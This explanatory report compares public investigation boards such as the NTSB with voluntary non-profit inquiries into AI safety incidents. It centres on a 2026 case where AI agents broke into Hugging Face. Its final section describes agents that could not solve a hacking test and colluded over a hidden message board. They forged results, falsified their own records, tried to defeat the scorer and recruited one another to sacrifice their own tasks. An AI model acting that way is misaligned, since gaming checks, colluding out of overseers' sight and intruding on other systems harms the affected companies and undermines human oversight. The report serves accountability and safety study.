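# Who should investigate AI safety incidents: public authorities or voluntary non-profit bodies

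## What an AI incident investigation is and who can carry one out

An AI incident investigation is an inquiry into how an AI system came to cause harm, or to do something that neither its developer nor its user intended, with the aim of preventing a repeat. The developer can investigate the incident itself, and it has the records, the engineers who trained the system and the computers to run it again. But it also has customers, investors and sometimes a court case to think about, so outsiders may doubt its findings even when they are right. American aviation deals with this problem by having a third party, the federal National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), investigate air crashes. The NTSB can demand evidence from the companies involved, and AI has no equivalent agency. In July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out a task over many steps with tools such as a command line or a browser)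 belonging to OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke into Hugging Face, an online platform that hosts open-source AI models. The outside researchers who examined the agents' behaviour came from non-profit organisations, and they could do so because OpenAI gave them access.

### Incidents and near misses

An AI incident, broadly defined, is an event in which an AI system causes harm or acts seriously outside what its developer or user intended. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Some events are both, such as when an agent escapes a sealed test environment but does no damage.

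Official definitions are often narrower. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the definitions in use and finds that they differ on whether to count events that could have caused harm but did not. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, counts an event as an AI incident only if it leads to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. The EU AI Act's definition of a "serious incident" also rests mainly on harm that has occurred. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, also includes "near harm". California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most capable models, falls between these approaches. Most of its "critical safety incidents" involve death, injury or a catastrophe, but one covers a model that deceives its developer to get around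 the developer's controls in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe, even if nobody is hurt.

The broad definition is better for learning from failures. An agent that escapes and finds nothing worth taking may have the same flaw in its training as one that escapes and finds hospital records, and the first case lets investigators discover the flaw with much less harm done. But the broad definition also covers many more cases. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI systems for dangerous abilities, documented 44 cases in a single report of May 2026 in which agents from the major developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Nobody could fully investigate all such cases, so investigators would have to choose which ones deserve it.

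### Investigation, reporting, audit and enforcement

The purpose of a safety investigation is to find the causes of an incident to prevent a repeat, not to assign blame or punish anyone. Other procedures examine the same events for other purposes, and in 2026 most of them were running at the same time.

Incident reporting means telling an authority or a public database that something has happened. Sidhu and colleagues found no consensus on whether a report should carry enough detail for causal analysis, merely flag an event for a closer look, or supply data on recurring patterns. Under the European Commission's draft template, the initial report covers only what went wrong and the likely cause. The definitive root cause goes in a final report, so someone still has to find it. GovAI's September 2026 policy brief, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, points out that OpenAI notified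 EU authorities of the Hugging Face attack, but that EU rules did not require an independent investigation of it.

An audit is a scheduled check of a company's practices against a standard, made whether or not anything has gone wrong. Some of METR's other work is close to auditing, such as its 2026 review of sections of the periodic risk reports of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Unlike an auditor, who starts from the practices a company claims to follow, an investigator starts from an event and may find problems that no standard covers.

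In a regulatory inquiry, an authority tries to determine whether a company broke a rule. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over their safety incidents. According to an unnamed source in Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*, the subpoenas sought documents on incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and content about privacy policies. These would help an investigator compare a company's promises with its conduct. Such an inquiry may find the technical cause of a failure, but it can succeed without doing so.

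Criminal inquiries suit AI incidents even less. Johnson (2026), in *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*, explains that the main American hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires a specific intent to enter a computer without authorisation, and that in many of the 2026 cases no human had asked for or suggested a break-in. A prosecutor who finds that nobody intended the intrusion may have to close the case, but a safety investigator would still need to find out why it happened.

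A lawsuit resolves a claim between parties. Each side looks for evidence that helps its case, and a settlement can end the matter before the facts come out. Engadget reported one such lawsuit, in which eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer-protection law. Legislators can also conduct inquiries. Senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions about the Hugging Face attack ahead of a planned subcommittee investigation, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*.

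Lawmakers can give an investigative body the power to obtain evidence without the power to punish. They can also rule out punishment while they negotiate the body's other powers. Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents* describes the ROOT CAUSE Act, a November 2026 bill to create a board that would identify the causes of major cyber incidents and recommend remedies. The board could not make or enforce rules, and its reviews would not determine legal liability.

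### Failures with no broken part

Investigators of machine failures usually look for a specific fault, such as a cracked bolt in an aircraft or a wrong instruction in a computer program. AI models can fail this way too, for example when someone makes a bad edit to the standing instructions that a developer gives its model. But much of a model's behavior comes from a different kind of process, which changes what counts as a cause.

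A developer trains a model by adjusting billions of numbers inside it. In the later stages of training, the model attempts tasks, and the developer's software scores each attempt on a measure such as the share of tests passed or the approval of human raters. An algorithm then adjusts the numbers slightly to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. After many rounds, the model tends to behave in ways that scored well. Nobody wrote that behaviour as instructions, so engineers cannot trace a fault to a particular line of code in the model.

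The score, however, only approximates what the developer wants. Training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well, including behaviour the developer would have rejected on sight. These mismatches matter more the more thoroughly the developer optimises the model against the score. A serious failure can therefore occur even when every component works as designed.

A small and harmless case shows the pattern. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its model GPT-4o that made it flatter people and agree with them too readily. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recounts OpenAI's explanation. The company had made several changes, including better use of user feedback. Each had looked beneficial on its own, but together they may have tipped the model into flattery. Users sometimes approve of an answer because it is agreeable rather than correct, so training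 on their approval can reward flattery. On this account, no part was defective. OpenAI had complete access to the model and its training records, yet its explanation is only a hypothesis.

To test a hypothesis like that, an investigator needs more than a record of what the model did. One method is to remove part of the training data, train the model again and see whether the behaviour disappears, which takes a lot of computing power and requires the developer's materials. This limits who can investigate these systems, because an outsider who sees only the logs of the event can describe the failure well but say little about its cause.

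Training is rarely the only cause, either. Ezell and colleagues divide the causes of agent incidents into three groups. System factors come from how the developer built the agent: the training data, the learning methods, the standing instructions and the code that connects the model to its tools. Contextual factors come from the situation, such as an ambiguous task, excessive permissions or a web page with hidden malicious instructions. Cognitive errors, a term borrowed from the study of human mistakes, are flaws in how the agent takes in information, interprets it, decides and acts. These errors are the most immediate cause of an incident and arise from the other two groups. If a malicious web page leads an agent to send private data to a stranger, the developer can improve the filter on incoming text and the user's organisation can block the page, since the weak filter and the page both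 contributed to the incident.

Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a non-profit, objected to this before a House committee in December 2026. According to Johnson, he argued that the hacking incidents "trace back to human decisions": people designed the test environments, issued the credentials, set the objectives and supervised the runs. He has a point, and METR has also attributed the incidents partly to developers who deliberately lowered their safeguards during tests. An investigation that examined the model's training but ignored the company's choices would be incomplete. But those choices explain only why the agents were able to hack, not why they did so, which matters to everyone who uses the same model in other settings.

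The opposite mistake is to read too much into what the agent did. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the research site Alignment Forum, argues that a bad action alone cannot show that a model knowingly acts against its developer's intent. An agent that deletes a log may be hiding something, or it may have misread an instruction to free up disk space. According to the post, closer study of alarming behaviour, which it calls "model forensics", has largely turned up benign explanations in the published research.

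### What an investigation has to answer

A complete investigation answers five questions. These cover most of the items in METR's detailed list, published in July 2026 and summarised by The Decoder.

1. What happened? The investigator establishes which models took part, under what conditions, and what they did in what order. Even this can stay unsettled for months. Johnson's article of December 2026 attributes the Hugging Face attack to models from OpenAI and Anthropic, while Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, who worked on OpenAI's premises, describe an attack by OpenAI's agents.
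2. Why did the system do it? Here the investigator follows the agent's reasoning through the event, rules out misunderstanding, and tries to trace the behaviour to particular training runs that rewarded it.
3. Why did the safeguards fail? The answer depends on which safeguards were active, and on whether the agent took steps to deceive people or acted together with other copies of the model.
4. Will it recur? To find out, investigators run the model again in similar situations, search the training data for similar episodes, and ask whether the agent would have gone further in other circumstances.
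5. What must change? The developer will have a plan, and someone has to judge whether it reaches the cause or only blocks this one route.

METR estimates that a full inquiry of this kind could take weeks or months, and suggests starting with narrower investigations that would give the public the basic facts sooner. Its inquiry at OpenAI was narrower in this way. Wijk and colleagues spent six days on site and answered seven agreed questions, mostly about how the agents reasoned and collaborated. OpenAI's planned remedies were out of scope, so nobody outside the company answered the fifth question above.

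### The range of investigators

A public investigation board is set up by law to carry out safety investigations, usually with compulsory powers, which are legal powers to demand documents, testimony, records or entry. The NTSB is the standard example. A voluntary investigation is carried out by an outside body that needs the developer's consent for access. METR's work at OpenAI was voluntary in this sense. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models for its experiments, and OpenAI kept a right to redact non-public information from the published report. A company's internal review is neither of these, even with outside help. The review OpenAI promised after the attack was internal, although Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported that it would be done "along with external advisors" and overseen by OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee.

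A public investigator may lack compulsory powers, and a law can let a non-profit investigate without the developer's consent. The US Cyber Safety Review Board examined major computer intrusions from 2022 until the government disbanded it in early 2025, but it had no subpoena power. An industry can also run its own non-profit. American nuclear operators have done so since 1979 through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which studies events at its members' plants and passes on the lessons. Morgan Plummer of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, asked Congress at the December hearing for something close to a legal right of access for non-profits. He proposed that the law give independent evaluators the access they need to verify safeguards and monitor developers.

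For any investigator, whom it answers to is a separate question from what happens when a developer refuses to cooperate. A public board without compulsory powers can end up with no evidence. A non-profit with a legal right of entry could learn more from an unwilling company, although its staff would hold no public office.

These distinctions became urgent in the second half of 2026. Johnson reports that AI models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other developers had carried out a series of hacks within six months. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* reported that in September, Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI wrote that no US government agency had "both the mandate and expertise" to investigate the technical facts of the Hugging Face attack and OpenAI's conduct. The FTC's subpoenas qualify that claim without refuting it, since the FTC can compel documents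 but was reportedly looking for violations of consumer-protection law. Johnson's *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* (2026) reports that Senator Ed Markey also proposed a federal investigating board in September. The ROOT CAUSE Act followed in November.

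## How a public investigation board works

The NTSB investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States, as well as selected accidents on railways, roads, waterways and pipelines. In its *Fiscal Year 2026 Budget Request* (2025), the board asked Congress for $145 million and said its 412 employees were leading or supporting more than 1,000 domestic investigations. Most of its aviation cases involve small aircraft and get little national attention, but one major accident shows the whole procedure. On the evening of 29 January 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter on a training flight collided with an American Airlines regional jet coming in to land. Both aircraft fell into the Potomac River, half a mile from Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people aboard.

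### From the collision to the vote

Federal rules require an aircraft's operator to notify the NTSB of an accident immediately and to preserve the wreckage and records until investigators take charge. The board keeps staff on call around the clock so a team can reach the scene before evidence moves or disappears. After the Washington collision, NTSB investigators went to the site and supervised the recovery of the wreckage from the water. FBI divers helped search for debris, according to the Southern Maryland Chronicle's *NTSB briefing provides timeline of CRJ Black Hawk collision over Potomac* (2025), while the board's staff analysed the voice and data recorders from both aircraft.

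The recorders showed that parts of two messages from the control tower had not reached the helicopter, which nobody in the tower could have known. About two minutes before the collision, the controller told the helicopter crew that the jet was "circling" to runway 33. The word "circling" is missing from the helicopter's voice recorder because radio reception was poor. About 20 seconds before the collision, the controller told the crew to pass behind the jet, but somebody in the helicopter pressed a microphone key for 0.8 seconds at that moment and blocked most of the instruction. The board's chairwoman, Jennifer Homendy, described these events to the Senate (Homendy (2026), in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*). If investigators had had only the tower's side of the conversation, they might have concluded that the crew had ignored a clear order.

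Investigators also interviewed the controllers. The controller who had spoken to both aircraft was handling aeroplanes and helicopters at once, jobs that the tower can split between two people. He said he had felt "a little overwhelmed" 10 to 15 minutes before the collision, when he had about ten aircraft to deal with. He had twelve to deal with 90 seconds before the collision.

The board can warn people before it finds the cause. In March 2025 the NTSB published a preliminary report with facts but no analysis, and on the same day it sent two urgent recommendations to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation and runs air traffic control. Flying, an aviation magazine, reported that the board wanted a permanent ban on helicopters along one stretch of the river route whenever commercial aeroplanes were using runway 33 or the same strip in the opposite direction.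 The board had counted more than 15,000 near misses between commercial aeroplanes and helicopters at the airport from October 2021 to December 2024, including 85 in which the aircraft came extremely close. According to CBS 58's *Helicopter just barely made contact with jet's wing*, the government had already announced changes to the helicopter routes within weeks of the crash.

In the summer of 2025 the board held a public hearing. The notice in the Federal Register (2025) lists subjects including the helicopter's altimeters, the design of the helicopter routes, the tower's procedures and the safety data that each organisation had collected. The board also publishes the evidence from a case in a file called the public docket, so outsiders can check its conclusions.

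The staff began by ruling out causes. The pilots were qualified and had probably had enough sleep. Neither aircraft showed any sign of mechanical failure, the weather was clear, and the tower had enough people on duty to staff the helicopter position separately. As with the OpenAI update that made GPT-4o flatter its users, no part had broken, so the staff had to look for the cause in how the parts worked together.

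The investigators found that the FAA had let helicopters fly directly beneath a landing path for airliners. After a near miss in 2013, a group of local controllers proposed moving or closing that part of the helicopter route, but heard little back from senior managers. When the group asked the FAA to mark dangerous spots on the helicopter chart, the FAA refused because it used the term "hotspots" for places on the ground. The FAA's automatic system for detecting risky encounters flagged 874 events around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025. The reviewers, who were largely checking whether anyone had broken a rule, classified none of them as a near midair collision.

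Three members of the five-seat board met to vote on the draft on 27 January 2026. American law requires them to hold such meetings in public, and Homendy (2026) said in *Opening Remarks on the Investigation into the Midair Collision* that members and staff had not discussed the draft together before. The staff had proposed 48 recommendations, according to the broadcaster KTVZ. The members approved 50, along with 74 findings, and sent 33 of the recommendations to the FAA and eight to the Army, according to the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026). Skores of CNN reported that the full report followed three weeks later and was nearly 400 pages long.

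The board also has to state a "probable cause", its formal conclusion about why an accident happened. Flying's *NTSB Issues Recommendations After Fatal D.C. Collision* quotes the probable cause in this case, which first cites the FAA's decision to place a helicopter route so close to a runway approach, then its failure to review its routes and act on warnings, and a system that relied too heavily on pilots seeing and avoiding each other. Board member Michael Graham told the meeting that any individual shortcomings "were set up for failure by the systems around them".

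### Legal powers and what they do to a witness

The board's powers grew out of a period when federal investigators had to rely on consent. *Federal Accident Investigations* (Rosa, 2018) describes how the Department of Commerce began investigating air crashes in 1926 without subpoena power. It published a few full reports but stopped when the airlines objected. When the press and members of Congress complained, the department replied that pilots talked to its investigators voluntarily and would stop if their words became public. It also feared that lawyers would use the reports to sue airlines out of business.

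This arrangement broke down after a 1931 crash killed Knute Rockne, a famous football coach. The public demanded an explanation, and the investigators issued several contradictory ones. They then found a defect that affected every aircraft of that type, and the government took the planes out of passenger service without telling the public why. In 1934 Congress passed a compromise. It required the department to publish the probable cause of every fatal accident and gave it the power to subpoena witnesses and evidence, but barred anyone from using its reports in court.

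Congress created the NTSB in 1967 inside the Department of Transportation, which also houses the FAA. A 1974 act, in force since 1975, made the board independent of the department and authorised it to evaluate the government agencies responsible for transport safety. That independence mattered in the Washington case, where the board named the FAA first in the probable cause and addressed most of its recommendations to it. Inside the department, the board would have had to publish those conclusions about the FAA while answering to the same Secretary.

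The board can still subpoena witnesses and documents and inspect aircraft. Under the U.S. Code, it can ask the Attorney General to sue to enforce its main powers over aircraft accidents. It cannot make safety rules or begin enforcement action, though it does decide appeals from pilots and others whom the FAA has penalised.

A subpoena threatens an engineer whose company built a part that may have failed, but it also helps her if she wants to talk, because she can tell her employer that she had no choice. The company also benefits, since its lawyers can hand over an embarrassing document without having to explain to shareholders why they volunteered it.

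The board cannot punish anyone, so an admission to its investigators does not lead straight to a fine. This should make witnesses more candid, but the protection is limited. The FAA takes part in aviation investigations, learns many of the same facts, and can bring its own enforcement case.

The bar on using reports in court matters more to her employer. Under section 1154(b) of title 49 of the U.S. Code, nobody may use any part of a board report in a civil suit for damages arising from the accident. The company can therefore help investigators reach an unwelcome conclusion without giving the victims' lawyers a government finding to read to a jury. However, Rosa explains that since two appeal decisions in the 1960s, courts have generally admitted the board's factual reports and excluded only its opinion on the cause. When the board began to put facts and cause in a single document, some judges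 excluded the whole document. Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report And Expert Opinion That Relied On It* reports that one federal court struck both a board report and the parts of an expert's declaration that relied on it. A claimant can still question the same witnesses and hire other experts. The section covers only suits for damages, so it does not protect against criminal prosecution.

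These rules do little for a witness who is afraid of her own boss. A government lawyer worried in 1930 that pilots would not talk to investigators because their airlines might fire them. Homendy described much the same fear among the FAA's staff in her account of the 2025 inquiry. Some people spoke to investigators only because they had retired or were about to, and one safety specialist refused to talk until her retirement was final. At the hearing, the board had to separate FAA managers from their subordinates because of concern that the managers were influencing the answers. It also asked every organisation involved to promise not to retaliate against witnesses. All of them agreed, although such a promise is hard to police once the investigators have left.

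Legal powers did not guarantee access to documents either. Homendy told the Senate that the FAA had repeatedly failed to provide information the board had requested, even after agreeing to, and had sometimes given incomplete answers. A private company facing lawsuits might be less forthcoming than the FAA, which is a public agency with a duty to promote safety. Enforcing a subpoena in court also takes time, so even an investigator with subpoena power has reason to prefer cooperation.

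### The party system

The board cannot employ an expert on every engine, aircraft and control tower in the country, so it relies on outside experts. Under its "party system", it invites organisations whose products or staff were involved in an accident to join the investigation. In the Washington case, these included PSA Airlines, which operated the jet for American Airlines; Sikorsky, which built the helicopter; GE Aerospace; the FAA; the Army; and the air traffic controllers' union. The pilots' union was a party to the hearing.

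Each party supplies technical staff, who work in groups under the board's investigators. The board does not accept lawyers or insurers as a party's representatives. The parties help establish the facts and may propose conclusions, but they do not write the board's analysis or vote on it.

This arrangement helps because a manufacturer's engineers know what a strange reading from their own equipment means and can start on a repair as soon as they recognise a defect. The parties can also check one another. The controllers' union had strong reason to challenge an account that blamed its members, and the Army and the FAA each had reason to point out the other's mistakes.

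The obvious difficulty is that many of the same organisations expect to be sued. The best-known failure came in the inquiry into TWA flight 800, a Boeing 747 that exploded off Long Island in July 1996, killing 230 people. The board concluded that fuel vapour in the centre wing tank had ignited, and much of the inquiry was about how the vapour had become so flammable. Air-conditioning equipment beneath the tank had heated it. Boeing, a party to the inquiry, had studied this kind of heating in 1980 for the US Air Force, which flew a military version of the 747, but the board did not receive the study until 1999. Boeing said its military side had produced the study and the people working on the TWA inquiry had not known about it.

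Even if that explanation is true, it exposes a weakness in the system. Investigators can hardly subpoena a document they do not know exists. They depend on the company to search its own files and recognise what is relevant, and a company facing hundreds of claims has little reason to search hard.

In *Safety in the Skies* (2000), a study commissioned by the board, the research institute RAND found that the organisations most likely to become parties were also the most likely to become defendants. This conflict of interest could damage an investigation, or at least public confidence in it. RAND also found that the board's staff were overstretched and needed better training and facilities. It mainly advised the board to add independent specialists from government laboratories, universities and other bodies with no stake in the outcome, so that the board could test what the parties told it.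 RAND did not recommend abolishing the party system, because the board could not replace the parties' expertise.

### What happens to the recommendations

NTSB recommendations are not binding. When the board sends one to the Secretary of Transportation, the Secretary must by law reply formally within 90 days and give reasons for any refusal. The board publishes the replies it receives and tracks whether recipients have carried out its recommendations.

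By the end of September 2024 the board had issued 15,555 recommendations to more than 2,500 recipients. It has long said that recipients adopt about four in five. That is impressive for a body with no power to give orders, but the figure gives a revised checklist the same weight as a costly new device in every cockpit. A board could have a high adoption rate even if recipients rejected the recommendations that would save the most lives.

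The board has recommended since 2008 that aircraft be required to carry ADS-B In, a receiver that shows pilots the traffic around them, but the FAA has not required it, as CBS News' *Deal on stalled airline safety bill announced by Cruz* (2026) reports. Aircraft in busy airspace already have to carry ADS-B Out, which broadcasts their position. According to the board, a collision-avoidance system that used ADS-B In could have given the jet's crew a first alert about the helicopter 59 seconds before the Washington collision.

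After the crash, the Senate unanimously passed the ROTOR Act, which included the board's recommendation on ADS-B In that the FAA had not carried out. The Pentagon endorsed the bill in December 2025 but withdrew its support a few days before the House voted, citing costs and security risks. In February 2026 the bill fell one vote short of the two-thirds majority it needed in the House, according to CBS News' *House passes aviation safety bill in response to deadly midair collision*.

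The House had its own bill, the ALERT Act. In February the board objected that the bill did not fully address its 50 recommendations, and the sponsors met board officials and rewrote the text. The board said in March, in the NTSB's *Statement from the National Transportation Safety Board* (2026), that the new version would require the government to take actions that would address the recommendations. The House passed it in April by 396 votes to 10. The board had no legal power over the bill, but the sponsors evidently wanted its approval.

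The main pilots' union and the victims' families were less satisfied with the bill. It gave some aircraft until the end of 2031 to carry collision-avoidance equipment and allowed portable receivers as an alternative, according to AVweb's *House Committee Advances ALERT Act*. The union wanted airliners to have a full built-in system. The families argued that the technology the bill relied on was not ready for sale, so companies would ask for exemptions and Congress would come under pressure to delay.

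By mid-November 2026, neither bill had become law. In October, eight months after the board's report, the Army published its own investigation, which found "breakdowns across all layers of conflict management", according to Roll Call's *Army findings inject urgency into air safety bill talks* (2026). On 17 November, Senators Ted Cruz and Maria Cantwell announced that negotiators from both chambers had agreed in principle to require ADS-B In on airliners and other civilian aircraft. They had not settled the rules for military aircraft, Funk (2026) reports in *Congress agrees on civilian plane locator mandate*. The compromise still had no text, according to AviationPros' *Lawmakers Advance Aviation Safety Legislation, Amid FAA Funding Debacle*, although Cruz hoped to pass it before the end of the year.

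The FAA acted on part of the problem by changing its own procedures. It took steps to keep helicopters and aeroplanes apart around the airport, and it stopped controllers from relying solely on pilots to see and avoid other aircraft. But almost 22 months after the crash, Congress had still not passed a law requiring aircraft owners to buy the receiver.

### How far the aviation model fits AI

A public board for AI could copy the NTSB's powers and procedures, but it would work under different conditions. An airliner crash is impossible to hide, but an AI agent that gets out of its test environment may leave traces only in the developer's own logs, so a board might never learn of the incident. Serious airline accidents are also rare enough for the NTSB to assign a large team to each one, whereas METR documented 44 AI cases in one report.

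Aviation resembles AI more in its near misses than in its crashes. Thousands of near misses occurred around Reagan National without harming anyone, and most of the evidence sat in databases that few people examined. The NTSB reconstructed the pattern expertly, but only after a crash had killed 67 people. An AI board that copied the NTSB's treatment of crashes would do better to use a different model for near misses.

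Investigators of AI incidents also lack a standard recorder. Airliners must carry devices that record known quantities in a known format, and an airline cannot choose to discard the data after a crash. AI developers keep transcripts of what their agents do, but no common standard specifies what these must contain or how long companies must store them. Even a perfect transcript would show only what the agent did, much as the helicopter's recorder showed which words the crew had heard. It would not show why training had produced that behaviour.

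The board sent 33 of its 50 recommendations to the FAA, which can change a route or write a rule for every airline. The United States has no comparable federal regulator for AI, so a new AI board would have to address most of its recommendations to developers or to Congress. The history of ADS-B In shows how slowly advice can be acted on even where a regulator exists.

The party system would also need changes. In Washington, several organisations knew enough about the airport to contradict one another. In an AI incident, the developer may be the only organisation that knows how it trained the model. Its competitors have the expertise to question its account, but the developer would be unlikely to want to show them its training methods. The board might therefore have only the independent specialists, whom RAND recommended as a supplement, to check what the developer said.

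Supporters of an AI board can reply that aviation also lacked some of these advantages at first. Federal investigators were at work in 1926 and had subpoena powers by 1934, but the government did not require airliners to carry flight data recorders until the late 1950s, or cockpit voice recorders until the 1960s. If investigators had waited for good instruments, they would have lost decades of lessons, including what the instruments needed to record.

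This answer is good on recorders but weaker on regulation, because the 1926 law that started federal crash investigations put them in the department responsible for promoting aviation, so investigators had a government body to work through from the beginning. The history of visibility is evidence against the answer, since Congress strengthened the investigators' powers in 1934 because everyone knew that Rockne's plane had crashed and nobody would say why. An AI board could begin work without standard logs and recommend better ones as it learned what was missing, but it would need a way to learn of incidents that only the developer had seen.

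## A voluntary investigation from invitation to publication

The researchers who examined the attack on Hugging Face had none of the NTSB's powers. They worked in OpenAI's offices on terms both sides had agreed beforehand, and they did not choose which weeks to look at.

According to The Decoder, OpenAI took at least a week after the first misbehaviour to realise that its own models were responsible, and by then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions in the attack over two and a half days. OpenAI announced that it would work with METR on a third-party assessment of "the model behavior observed during the incident". This wording suggested that the assessment would cover the agents rather than the company.

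### METR's proposal and OpenAI's terms

On 28 July 2026 METR published a post on how independent researchers could investigate incidents like this one. It covered which questions to answer, what access investigators might need and how to share their findings. METR wanted outside researchers to lead investigations of the most serious incidents, or at least review them in depth.

According to The Decoder, METR asked for extensive access. Investigators would need to run every model involved to see whether it misbehaved again in a similar situation. They would also need to interview staff and obtain either complete transcripts or working copies of the environments in which the agents had run. They would run an AI classifier (a model that sorts text into categories) over the training data to count how often similar episodes had occurred during training. For an even deeper inquiry, METR suggested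 ablation tests, which retrain the model without part of its data.

The next day METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit that studies AI risks, reached an agreement with OpenAI on something much narrower. Three people would do the work: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood, who joined as a contractor to METR. The plan gave them two days in OpenAI's offices. Wijk and colleagues list the seven questions they had to answer:

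1. Which models took part, and did OpenAI use them internally, only test them, or never intend to release them?
2. What prompts and instructions did the agents receive?
3. What were the agents' key actions, and in what order?
4. How did the agents reason, and how did their reasoning change?
5. Did they take active steps to conceal what they were doing?
6. Did separate copies of the models collaborate to a significant extent, and how?
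7. Did the test they were taking contribute to the misbehaviour?

The first six have close counterparts in METR's post. OpenAI asked for the seventh. That was a reasonable request, but the answer could shift some of the blame from the models to the test.

The agreement left out three of the questions in METR's post: whether the attack belonged to a wider pattern of incidents, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour and what might correct it. It also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the security breach, and the quality of the company's own investigation and planned remedies.

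OpenAI also set the period under investigation, which ran from 26 June, when a model first gained administrator control of an internal software store, to 13 July, the day of the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face. At Black Hat, a computer security conference, OpenAI had said that agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May and kept breaking into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. In practice the researchers covered an even shorter period, because nearly everything they read dated from 7 July or later.

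The investigation's questions left out at least one important decision that people made during the period it covered. On 4 July heavy traffic from agents caused an outage in the software store. OpenAI's security staff began to investigate the next day, and the company paused some evaluations. On 6 July it switched to a fresh copy of the store, which erased the messages agents had been leaving there for one another, and on 7 July it approved a restart. By the following afternoon agents were exchanging messages through the store again. The NTSB spent much of the Washington inquiry on decisions like this one. Nobody outside OpenAI had a mandate to ask who had approved the restart or what they knew at the time.

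METR took no payment, but the researchers estimate that they used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's models free of charge. OpenAI had the right to redact non-public information, with the single exception, agreed at the outset, that the researchers could outline the scope and terms of their work. Without that exception, readers could not have judged how much the inquiry had left out.

### Three visits

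The first visit began on the evening of 29 July and ended late on 31 July. OpenAI first gave the researchers about 80 transcripts that it had selected and about 150,000 entries from the agents' message board. They asked for more and received about 200 more transcripts and the full set of 1.2 million entries, which arrived late on the last day. In the draft they sent to OpenAI on 1 August, they wrote that they could not draw confident conclusions, because they did not know exactly how the company had put the data together or how much was missing.

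On 3 August the investigators sent OpenAI a proposal for a broader set of records. They also offered to continue without those records, as long as they could describe the gaps. OpenAI chose to continue without them because assembling the full records would have taken substantial extra time. It invited the investigators back for 5 and 6 August.

During that second visit, the researchers measured the gaps in their transcripts by taking a random sample of messages from the board and trying to trace each one to the agent that wrote it. Fifteen of the sampled messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the researchers could find the author of only three of them in their set of about 285 transcripts. OpenAI repeated the test with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30 per cent of the activity. OpenAI had selected the transcripts by searching for signs of an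 intrusion, and that search had missed most of the attack.

OpenAI then collected a much fuller set of transcripts and invited the researchers back for 15 and 16 August. This time it supplied 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple text search for agents that had used the main message board. The researchers repeated their test on 100 messages, tracing 93 to the exact action that produced them and matching another six to an agent in the set.

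The extra visits changed the findings. The researchers discovered only on the third visit that agents had falsified parts of their own records. They also learned that a word they had taken for a project phase was the name of an agent, usually the one that had coordinated much of the work. OpenAI deserves credit for both invitations, but if it had kept to the original two-day plan, the public report would have been based on less than a third of the relevant activity.

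By the end, the researchers had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw written reasoning, more than 70,000 distinct messages and files from the board, and interviews with nine OpenAI researchers. They could not search the company's systems and had to ask for each set of data. About 95 per cent of the activity came from an unreleased research model that OpenAI calls its "highly-persistent internal model". The researchers could not run this model, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted after the incident. OpenAI told them that its own researchers could not use it either.

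| What METR asked for in July 2026 | What the researchers had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Every model involved, to run again | GPT-5.6 Sol only, which accounted for about 5% of the activity |
| Complete transcripts or environments | About 1,300 transcripts, covering a little over 90% of activity on the main message board |
| Interviews with staff | Nine researchers |
| A search of the training data for similar episodes | Outside the agreement |
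| Ablation tests | Outside the agreement |

Locking away a model that had just attacked another company was an understandable precaution, but it ruled out the most direct way of learning whether the model would do it again.

### What the agents did

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent receives a target program with a known weakness and must use that weakness to retrieve a secret string of text, called a flag. The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the targets cannot be broken into through the intended weakness. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone, and gave some of them budgets large enough to run for days.

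Agents with impossible tasks started looking for ways to cheat. Some noticed traces of other agents in the shared software store and realised they could leave messages there. On the evening of 8 July, one of them set up what became the main board, which about 1,200 agents eventually used. According to the summary by Wijk and colleagues, within four hours of the first message the agents had worked out a general way to produce the flag for any task without breaking into anything.

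They could have submitted those flags and passed. But the agents had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded from it that the scoring program would check their transcripts and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, but hundreds of agents worked over the next few days to get past the one they expected.

The agents tried to replace the target programs with easier ones, falsify the records of their own actions, and interfere with the scorer. One agent sent out hundreds of assignments. Some experiments were likely to make the agent running them fail its own task, so other agents looked for volunteers, preferably ones with little budget left or ones that expected to fail anyway. One agent that still had a very large budget hesitated before agreeing to take part. "Our own utility maybe already near zero," it wrote. "Sacrifice rational."

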